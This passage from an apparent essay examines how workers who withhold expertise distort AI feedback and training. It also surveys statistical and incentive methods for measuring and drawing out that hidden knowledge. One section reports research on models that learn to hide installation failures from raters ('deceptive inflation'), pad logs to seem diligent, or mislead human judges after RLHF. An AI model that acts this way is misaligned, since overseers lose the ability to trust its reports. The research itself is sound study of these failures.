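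Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether statistics could undo the bias. They simulated users who were more likely to complain than to praise, using a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4 and treating those scores as the truth. A simple average of the feedback was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method, which groups conversations by topic and estimates how often users respond to each, was wrong by 4 to 13 points, but only when they gave it rough estimates of how often thumbs-up arrived and how heavily thumbs-down outnumbered them. Without this information, similar methods were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

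A chatbot company can find both of those facts in its own records. The insurer would need to know how much more likely its examiners are to withhold an expert correction than a routine one, and the examiners have strong reasons not to disclose that.

The meaning of missing feedback also varies with the task. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers systems that learn from behaviour such as copying an answer. People often copy a factual answer they like, but they rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. Engineers who treat every uncopied reply as a failure will therefore underrate conversation. An insurer that counts every uncorrected draft as a success will make the opposite mistake and think its model is better than it is.

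### What a reward model learns from withheld votes

Withholding can also distort a reward model, which engineers fit to people's choices between answers. Fitting one amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. With only two answers, this means turning round the formula that links scores to choices. If a share p of raters prefer A, the fitted difference is:

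r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters compare two drafts of a claims decision. In draft A the insurer questions the drying bill, and in draft B it pays the bill. Three in ten raters are experts, who always prefer A. The others choose A 30% of the time, because B looks friendlier and they don't know what is wrong with the bill.

| How the experts vote | Share preferring A | Fitted difference |
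|---|---|---|
| All honestly | 51% | +0.04 |
| Half honestly, half like the others | 40.5% | −0.38 |
| All like the others | 30% | −0.85 |

A is very slightly ahead when the experts vote honestly, but B is clearly ahead when they vote like everyone else. In that case, a million more votes from the same people would only make the estimate of −0.85 more precise.

Training then magnifies the difference. In the standard set-up, the trained model's odds of producing A rather than B are its starting odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the model starts out producing each draft half the time and β is 0.2. After training, it produces A 55% of the time if the experts are honest, but just over 1% of the time if they hide what they know, even though three in ten raters know A is right.

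Honest voting by experts doesn't fully solve the problem. Even when they all vote for A, it leads only narrowly, because the reward model gives each draft one score and treats raters as interchangeable, averaging the experts' knowledge with other people's guesses. Engineers could count only the experts' votes, but this would not help if the experts voted like everyone else. If the experts openly refused to vote, the fitted difference would also be −0.85, but the engineers would know that 30% of their raters had abstained.

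### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also reward the wrong answer in good faith because someone else has withheld information from them. At the insurer, a quality team might rate the model's drafts without knowing about the drying equipment because the examiner never mentioned it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training does when raters see only part of what an AI system did. It assumes that a rater uses what she sees to form a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever behaviour she believes was better, with some random error. Ordinary training then produces the behaviour that looks best to her, even if other behaviour would be better.

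In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and a rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains no message about a particular program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped that program or tried to install it, failed, and hid the failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure looks better to her than an honest error message, and the assistant learns to hide its failures. They call this deceptive inflation.

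Suspicious raters create a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped the work. The assistant learns to produce a long log that nobody wants to read, to prove that it did the job. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and training settles on the wrong behaviour, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, so here too, collecting more of them would not fix the problem.

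Lang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the training method is given exactly what the rater would believe after seeing each log. In four test cases with a simulated rater, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted method found it three times. They attribute one of those successes to luck. The adjusted method failed once because the votes fitted more than one account of what the rater wanted, and it had no way to choose between them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further and suggests that, in simple cases, engineers could train the reward model only on what the rater saw instead of the full record.

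Experiments with people show similar problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

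Raters may also give feedback before they know how the AI's advice will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants to help people choose products when they couldn't see some of the features, such as a television's resolution. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. They tested both versions with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people knew what they had bought, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first version and 23% with the second.

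An examiner often learns months later that a contractor overcharged or that a refused claim was genuine. If she doesn't tell the insurer, it has only the approvals she gave before she knew, which are like the ratings that trained the worse assistant.

Lang and colleagues' remedy depends on raters voting according to their beliefs. If an examiner knows that a draft is bad and approves it anyway, a method that infers her beliefs from her votes will produce the wrong answer.

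### Raters who want to steer the model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that raters are honest. In its model, several raters want different things from an AI system, and each may vote falsely to pull the result towards her own preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by voting falsely.

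Existing methods are not strategyproof, as a small example adapted from their proof shows. One rater cares only about the speed of a claims decision and another only about its thoroughness. Policy A scores ½ for speed and ½ for thoroughness, while policy B scores ¾ for speed and 0 for thoroughness. If both raters vote honestly, A totals 1 and B totals ¾, so the method chooses A.

The first rater can do better by pretending to dislike thoroughness as much as she likes speed. A then seems to be worth nothing to her, so its apparent total falls to ½. B's total is still ¾, so the method chooses B. She gets ¾ instead of ½, and the other rater gets nothing.

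Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost worthless. They also prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method, in which no rater can gain by misreporting, can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. For the insurer's six examiners, that would be one-sixth. The proof uses a classic result about elections. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or choose between only two fixed options.

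They get round this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. They estimate what each rater wants separately, take the median for each feature instead of the average, and err on the side of caution where the estimates are uncertain. If three raters give thoroughness weights of 0, 1 and 1, and the first changes hers to −1, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.33 but the median stays at 1. Raters still have some incentive to lie because the estimates are imprecise, but it shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

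This remedy could backfire at the insurer. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat disagreements between raters as differences in taste, but the experts in the drying-bill example disagree with the others because they know more. Only three in ten raters are experts, so the median rater isn't one, and the median score difference would be −0.85 even if every expert voted honestly. Using the median stops one person from pulling the result towards her own tastes, but it also ignores anything that only a minority knows.

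These theorems show what raters could gain, but not how often anyone votes this way. To do it well, a rater would have to understand how the engineers combine the votes, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) includes the same condition in its warning about strategic annotators. Hiding expertise takes much less calculation, since an examiner only has to vote as a novice would.

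### Who opts out

Open refusal can also unintentionally lower the quality of the data that remains. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites a study in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If a developer started with equal numbers of both and left out every site that blocks a crawler, the reputable share would fall from 50% to about 31%.

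Missing information needn't harm a model much if the same facts appear elsewhere. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, leaving out opted-out websites barely affected models' general knowledge, and removing another 1,158 news publishers made almost no further difference. They think this is because other sites republish or repeat the news. But the models trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and were more easily fooled by altered facts.

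It is also hard to tell why a site has opted out. Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% of each country's sites had opted out of AI training. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from settings that a web platform or hosting company had switched on by default. In Hungary, Germany and Poland, such defaults accounted for 15% to 20%. Many sites are therefore missing from training data because of these defaults rather than their owners' objections to AI.

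Statistics on opting out have this kind of gap too. Researchers often take their lists of websites from Common Crawl, an archive that collects only pages its crawler is allowed to visit. When Lawenda compared such a list with a random sample of registered Slovak addresses, the list missed about a third of the opt-outs because it excluded sites that block Common Crawl.

Refusal also depends on what people get in return. Google began letting websites leave its AI-written search summaries without losing their place in ordinary results. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) followed 22,000 sites that had blocked AI crawlers and found that, on average, Google cited them as often after this change as before, which suggests that few of them left. A likely reason is that a citation brings visibility and some visitors, while training brings a site little or nothing. An examiner might similarly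 refuse to train a model but willingly answer its questions about a claim she wants settled.

People can also withdraw data after supplying it. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) studied groups who coordinate their deletion requests or choose what to delete based on how the model behaves. In experiments on image recognition, well-chosen requests changed the models' behaviour significantly. This suggests that a union could do more damage by withdrawing its members' most useful examples than by withdrawing the same number at random, provided the company could carry out the deletions.

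### How much AI can learn without willing people

Missing human information matters less for the many tasks on which developers can train AI systems without people's cooperation. A computer can test whether a program runs correctly or whether a mathematical proof is valid, so nobody has to rate the answer. When no such test exists, another AI system can often rate it. Liang and colleagues cite research in which AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback. Their own experiment supports this, since an AI judge supplied all the feedback used to train the better shopping assistant. Developers can also have models write synthetic data, such as thousands of practice claims with worked decisions.

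The insurer could do a lot of this. Software can check sums, policy dates and duplicate payments without an examiner's input. A model that reads every invoice might detect that one contractor bills for more drying days than others, and so learn the examiner's rule from data she doesn't control. Her silence would then do the company very little harm.

But nobody can check an outcome that wasn't recorded. The insurer learns how wet a wall was only if it sends an inspector, and it probably sends one only when an examiner is suspicious. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are recorded only in the cases a decision-maker chose. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the problem in medicine, where a hospital gives a definitive test mainly to patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease. A model that performs well on those patients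 may do badly on everyone else. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows why the decision-maker's private knowledge makes this worse. If an examiner chooses which claims to inspect for reasons that aren't on file, analysts may be able to estimate only a range for the model's accuracy on the uninspected claims.

Expert judgement is also hard to replace, though models need less of it than they used to. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve faulty answers with and without feedback. A large model fixed 86.3% of planted errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised its success rate from 70% to 89%. A small model gained much more in both tests.

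An AI judge often couldn't recognise the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that the large model had fixed only with feedback, and asked a stronger model to choose between the fixed and unfixed answers. It chose the fixed answer in only 54.6% of cases. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but that number is less reliable because human and automatic judgements of what counted as fixed often disagreed. The large model was also worse at judging answers to questions where it had needed feedback.

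A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore lose little on most answers but a lot on the few that the model can't correct alone. If the examiners are withholding their expert corrections, those few are the cases missing from the log, and the AI judge is unlikely to notice. The planted-error test is limited because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it. The result shows the value of knowing about an error, and that knowledge need not come from a human.

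Facts that exist only inside a firm are the clearest example of knowledge that a model can't generate. Bridgewater needed its own experts to train an accurate model, and the clinicians in Jeong and colleagues' study often added facts that the software had never received. Synthetic data can't fill this gap. A model can write 10,000 practice claims about flooded houses, but without evidence about the contractor's drying equipment, it will present his bills as normal in every one.

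Incident reports are hard to replace for a similar reason. Suppose the claims model wrongly refuses a series of flood claims and most of the claimants give up. The insurer never investigates those claims, so it has no outcome to check the model against. Unless an examiner reports them, they look like claims the model was right to refuse.

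## Ways to measure and draw out withheld information

An insurer that suspects its examiners of leaving errors out of the log can search for the errors itself or give the examiners a reason to record them. Searching has the better record, mostly in hospitals and injury registers. Economists have also designed payments that reward honesty even when nobody can check the answer, but these have worked less well in practice than in theory.

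### Random audits

Suppose the insurer picks 50 expert claims at random and asks independent reviewers to decide them without seeing the model's draft or what the examiner did. In the earlier example, the model gets 20% of expert claims wrong and examiners correct a fifth of those errors. The reviewers should find about 10 bad drafts, while the log contains corrections to about 2 of the 50. If the true error rate were only 4%, the rate of corrections in the log, an audit of this size would almost never find 10 bad drafts.

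A sample of 50 claims gives only a rough estimate. If 10 contain errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. But the examiners don't influence which claims are sampled, and that matters more than the sample's size. The insurer needs to sample expert claims separately, because 50 claims drawn from all 1,000 would include only seven or eight expert ones, with one or two errors among them.

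Voluntary reports pick up about 4% of the harm that reviewers find in patients' records, according to a 2016 review cited in the *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, so the American hospitals described earlier aren't unusual in missing most harm. *Trust but verify* reports that active checks in Zimbabwe's male circumcision programme found complications in an average of 4.62% of cases, well above the rate in routine reports. Applied to three years of operations at six sites, that rate suggests that staff may have missed about 3,000 complications. The routine records also disagreed with each other. Over the same three months, one site's register listed five complications and the national database listed none.

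The insurer's main difficulty would be finding reviewers who know what the examiner knows and have nothing to gain by keeping quiet about it. Her five colleagues have the expertise, but also the same reason to protect it. Retired examiners or experts from another company might be better, although an outsider may never have heard of the contractor who pads his bills. Reviewers also disagree. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* describes estimates of harm from patients' records as highly sensitive to how far reviewers agree and how confident they are. Reviewers can't find what isn't in the file, either. An invoice for twelve days of drying looks the same whether or not the wall was wet, so for some claims the insurer would have to send an inspector before the wall dries.

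An audit can find the errors but can't show whether the examiner noticed them. To find out, the insurer could add a few drafts with known faults to her work and see which ones she corrects. If she queried padded bills before the model arrived and now approves them, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. This test only works for rules that at least one person has already revealed, because someone has to know about a fault to plant it.

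### Comparing two sources

Auditors miss errors too, and so does every other source. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many errors two sources have both missed. Suppose that in one year staff report 60 errors, customer complaints reveal 40, and 24 errors appear in both. Staff therefore reported 24 of the 40 errors that customers found, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of all errors, their 60 reports imply a total of 100:

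total = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two sources contain 76 different errors between them, so another 24 are missing from both. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used this reasoning in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

In *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022) tested the method on deaths from work injuries in Norway. Over four years, the labour inspectorate recorded 171 deaths and the register of causes of death recorded 141, with 98 in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 246. The two registers contained 214 different deaths, which implies that both had missed 32. When Gjertsen and colleagues added compensation and insurance records, they found exactly 32 more. The match was partly luck, because the estimate's margin of error ran from 216 to 279. Some deaths may also be missing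 from all four sources.

The formula assumes that an error in one source is no more likely than any other error to be in the second. Withholding can easily break this assumption. Suppose there are another 50 errors in which the insurer overpaid for drying equipment. The examiners keep quiet about them, and the customers don't complain because their houses are dry. The counts are still 60, 40 and 24, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150.

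The estimate is also too low, though by less, if some errors are merely harder for both sources to catch:

| | Routine errors | Expert errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Reported by staff | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by the second source | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| In both | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Estimate | 100 | 50 | 129 |

Estimating the two groups separately solves the problem here, but the estimate for expert errors depends on just two shared cases. If there had by chance been only one, the estimate would have been 100 instead of 50. The formula can also overestimate the total. If examiners don't report errors that a customer has already complained about, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows.

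Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, used capture-recapture to compare two Swedish sources: a national register, which employers report to, and the records of an insurance company, which employees report to directly. They estimated that 22.6% of injuries to workers in precarious jobs were missing from both, compared with 15.0% for workers in standard jobs. Fear of losing a job could explain the difference, but so could less training and not knowing how to report an injury. If fear keeps some precarious workers' injuries out of both sources, the estimate for them is too low and the real gap is wider.

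Software companies have a similar problem when several inspectors read the same document for defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates with the actual number of defects in real documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version of the method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. An insurer that already struggles to find one reviewer for each audited claim would need at least four to follow their advice.

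The second source is more useful if it doesn't rely on anyone volunteering information. In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, spontaneous reports captured 6.1% of the estimated cases, while a close assessment of a particular group of patients identified 75%. For the insurer, moisture readings would be a better second source than another questionnaire for the examiners.

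### Selection models

Statisticians who have only one data source can try to model how people decide what to enter in it. A selection model has one equation for the quantity of interest and another for whether anyone records it, and it allows the unmeasured influences on each to be related. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version.

For example, a large insurer might ask its examiners how much the model overpays on each claim with a long drying bill, and let them leave the answer blank. It sends a reminder to a randomly chosen half of them. Examiners who get no reminder answer for 50% of claims, and the average overpayment they enter is $840. Those who get one answer for 90%, and their average is $960. Since the average is higher when more people answer, the blanks probably hide larger overpayments. The model uses the two groups to work out what the average would be if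 everybody answered:

recorded average = true average + c × λ

Here c measures how strongly willingness to answer is related to the size of the overpayment. If both follow a bell curve, λ depends only on the share of claims for which examiners give an answer. It is about 0.8 when that share is 50%, 0.2 at 90%, and zero at 100%. Solving the two equations gives c = −200 and a true average of $1,000.

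This correction works only if the reminder affects whether examiners answer but not what they say. If it also makes them check the bills more carefully, some of the rise from $840 to $960 comes from that checking and not from withholding. The bell curve also has to hold for the last 10% of claims, for which the insurer has no answers. An examiner who never reveals her best rule, with or without a reminder, could be hiding overpayments of any size in those claims.

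Selection models also need data that show which answers are missing. An examiner who approves a padded bill has in effect entered an overpayment of zero, which the model treats as a real answer. Selection models therefore work better for open refusal than for concealment.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

An insurer can easily pay for good corrections if it can check them later. Peer prediction is meant for cases where it can't check them, and has the insurer pay each person according to how well her report predicts someone else's.

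Suppose two examiners separately judge the same draft. The insurer knows that examiners privately think 20% of such drafts are bad. It also knows that an examiner thinks a draft is bad 70% of the time when the other examiner does, and 7.5% of the time when the other thinks it is fine. The insurer turns each examiner's report into a forecast of the other's report. It pays her $3 plus the natural logarithm of the probability her forecast gave to what the other examiner reported.

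An examiner who thinks the draft is bad and expects her colleague to be honest will earn $2.39 on average for saying so and $1.16 for approving it. She therefore does better by being honest, even though the insurer never finds out whether the draft was bad. But the two examiners could agree to approve everything, and each would then get $2.92 every time, compared with an average of $2.66 if both were honest.

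The insurer also needs to know those percentages in advance, which is difficult if its examiners have been hiding what they think. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, gets around this by asking everyone two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? It then scores each answer as follows:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

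An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the natural log of the ratio between the share of people who gave it and the geometric mean of the shares people predicted. If 20% of examiners say that a bill is padded and people expected 10% to say so, those examiners each score ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. The other 80% gave an answer that people expected from 90%, so they each score ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12.

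This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An examiner who has spotted the padding will expect more of her colleagues to have spotted it than one who missed it would. She also knows that those who missed it will predict few "padded" answers, which lowers the average prediction. She should therefore expect "padded" to be more common than predicted, even if she thinks most people will say the bill is fine. Experts often hold minority views, so this is an advantage over paying people to agree with the majority.

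This scoring method works less well when people know each other's views. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the gap between the scores for honest and dishonest answers shrinks towards zero when everybody knows how common each answer is. Six examiners who have lunch together every day may come close to knowing this.

The truth serum doesn't prevent collusion either. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that, as with peer prediction, people can coordinate on dishonest answers that score at least as well as honest ones. In the full version, people also lose points for inaccurate predictions, and the scoring can be set so that the group's points add up to zero. If all six examiners agree to call every bill fine, and predict that everyone will, each scores zero, so the group loses no points by keeping the rule secret.

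### Tests with people

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were invented. They paid some participants 10 cents for every item they claimed to know, and this group claimed to recognise 42% of the invented items. They paid others the same 10 cents but also told them that the third with the highest Bayesian Truth Serum scores would each win $25. This second group claimed to recognise 14% of the invented items.

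In a second experiment, with 117 people, Weaver and Prelec raised the payment for claiming to know an item to 25 cents and told participants after each answer how much it had earned. The truth serum reduced false recognition from 55% to 16%. People with a reason to exaggerate did so less as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments rather than simply believing the instructions.

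These are large effects, but the participants were exaggerating what they knew, whereas the examiner is pretending to know less. The truth serum didn't make people admit to more knowledge. In the second experiment, people with no reward for exaggerating recognised slightly fewer of the real items when their pay was based on the truth serum (54% instead of 58%).

In *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable practices in their own research. Those given incentives to be honest admitted to more, especially the practices that respondents thought hardest to defend. But the survey was anonymous, so it doesn't show what people would admit to if a manager could trace their answers.

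Later studies have been less encouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat an earlier result with 706 people, and the truth serum made no significant difference to any of seven questions. Most of these were philosophical questions, such as whether torture can be permissible, so people may have had little reason to lie. That explanation is less plausible for *Does Truth Pay?*, which asked 877 people how far they agreed with statements that many would be embarrassed to endorse. The researchers expected people scored by the truth serum to endorse these statements more than the control group did, but they endorsed them less. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to build trust, didn't significantly help.

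Lehmann calls the evidence that such methods make people more honest "limited and generally weak", and suggests that simpler ones might be easier to test and apply. An employer would also have to decide how much of the payment rule to explain. *Belief Elicitation* tested a different rule, meant to reward honest reports of probabilities. When people had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were wrong, and they were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the amounts. But examiners who already distrust their employer are unlikely to accept a bonus that it won't explain.

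The form of the bonus matters too. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees for peer prediction assume every extra point is worth the same to the person who earns it. This assumption fails when only the top third win a prize, or when people need a minimum score to keep their jobs. Zhang and colleagues propose methods in which honesty gives a person at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does.

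Even a perfect scoring rule fails if people gain more from staying silent than from the payment. In their first experiment, Weaver and Prelec set the payments so that honesty would earn about twice as much as lying. Someone who claimed to know everything would have gained about $4 in recognition payments, while the reward for honesty was a one-in-three chance of $25, worth about $8. They didn't test what happens when lying earns more.

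In the example of the padded bill, the honest answer scores 0.81 points more than the dishonest one. At the $1.50 per point that Weaver and Prelec paid in their second experiment, the difference is worth about $1.20. If the examiner expects to lose $5,000 in future pay by revealing her rule, the insurer would have to offer more than $6,000 per point. That would also give her and her colleagues a much stronger reason to work out how to manipulate the scores.

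### Peer scoring in AI training

AI developers have begun to use these methods, often with models in place of people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that raters' incentives matter even before a reward model is trained, because they determine which preferences end up in the data. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A judge model, which may be weaker than the models it judges, estimates how likely one model is to give a particular answer. It then sees a second model's answer and revises its estimate. The second model earns a reward if its answer improved the judge's prediction. For example, if the probability the judge gives to the first model's actual answer rises from 20% to 40%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69.

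This method can reward a model for a correct answer that the judge couldn't have produced itself. But it works poorly for knowledge that nobody else has. If no other model has information about the drying equipment, an answer that mentions it won't help the judge predict the other models' answers. A human examiner who is the only person to know a rule would have the same problem.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum to train models not to simply tell users what they want to hear. In one training group, all the answers converged on one option while the predictions stayed spread out, and the group scored highly. If every answer is A and the average prediction for A is 70%, each answer scores ln(1/0.7) = 0.36, whether or not A is true. The convergence affected the score much as collusion would, although the models hadn't coordinated.

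Developers can also check human raters indirectly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and judges the quality of users' ratings by whether they prefer the better model's answers. This should catch people who click at random, but it is unlikely to catch an expert who chooses the better answer in ordinary cases and votes like a novice only on questions where they want to hide what they know.

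Other developers charge raters for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several such payment rules, many based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the harm her vote does to everyone else. In their example of two raters, one gained ¼ by lying about her preferences, which made the other lose ½. Under this rule she would pay that ½, so lying would no longer be worthwhile. But an expert who hides what she knows gives up influence, and she pays nothing if her vote doesn't change the result.

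### Rewards and guarantees at work

Employers have simpler options than a truth serum, such as paying for useful knowledge, crediting the people who supply it, limiting what the company does with it, or promising that nobody will lose a job because of it. Economic theory suggests that completion bonuses and collective ownership would help, and air traffic controllers in Denmark reported far more mistakes after the country combined legal protection with a duty to report. None of this directly shows what workers will share with an AI system.

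*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a bonus that an insurer could adapt. Participants do a task with AI advice and earn a small reward for correct answers. They can earn a bonus worth twice as much by solving a problem correctly themselves, but only when the AI is unsure. They keep the bonus even if their answer matches the AI's, so they have no reason to disagree for the sake of it.

The task needs no specialist knowledge, so the participants have no expertise to hide. If an insurer's examiners have been approving padded bills, a model trained on those approvals may be very confident that the bills are fine. An insurer that offered the bonus only on uncertain drafts would then offer none on the claims where the examiner's knowledge is most useful. It could avoid this by also offering the bonus on a random sample of confident drafts.

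It should also avoid paying examiners by the number of corrections they make. Briand and colleagues warn that if a company sets a minimum number of defects, inspectors may find just enough to pass, and examiners with a quota could easily fill it with trivial changes. Paying only for corrections that an audit confirms would be safer. But if the audit also leads to punishment for bad approvals, examiners will have one more reason to see the system as a monitor.

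The studies of giving data to AI haven't tested these offers. Cullen and colleagues offered everyone the same $10, so their experiment doesn't show what a larger payment would do. Song and colleagues only asked people how credit, control and job protection would affect their willingness to share.

A company with many claims offices could run that test by giving a written job guarantee to examiners in a randomly chosen half of its offices, then auditing expert claims in all of them. If examiners normally correct 20% of expert errors and the guarantee doubles that to 40%, the company would need about 80 expert errors per group for a good chance of detecting the difference. At an error rate of 20%, that means auditing about 400 expert claims per group, plus more because examiners in the same office tend to behave alike. A third group of offices could get a promise that managers will never use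 the log in disciplinary cases. If that promise led to more corrections than the job guarantee, the examiners were probably more worried about being watched than about being replaced.
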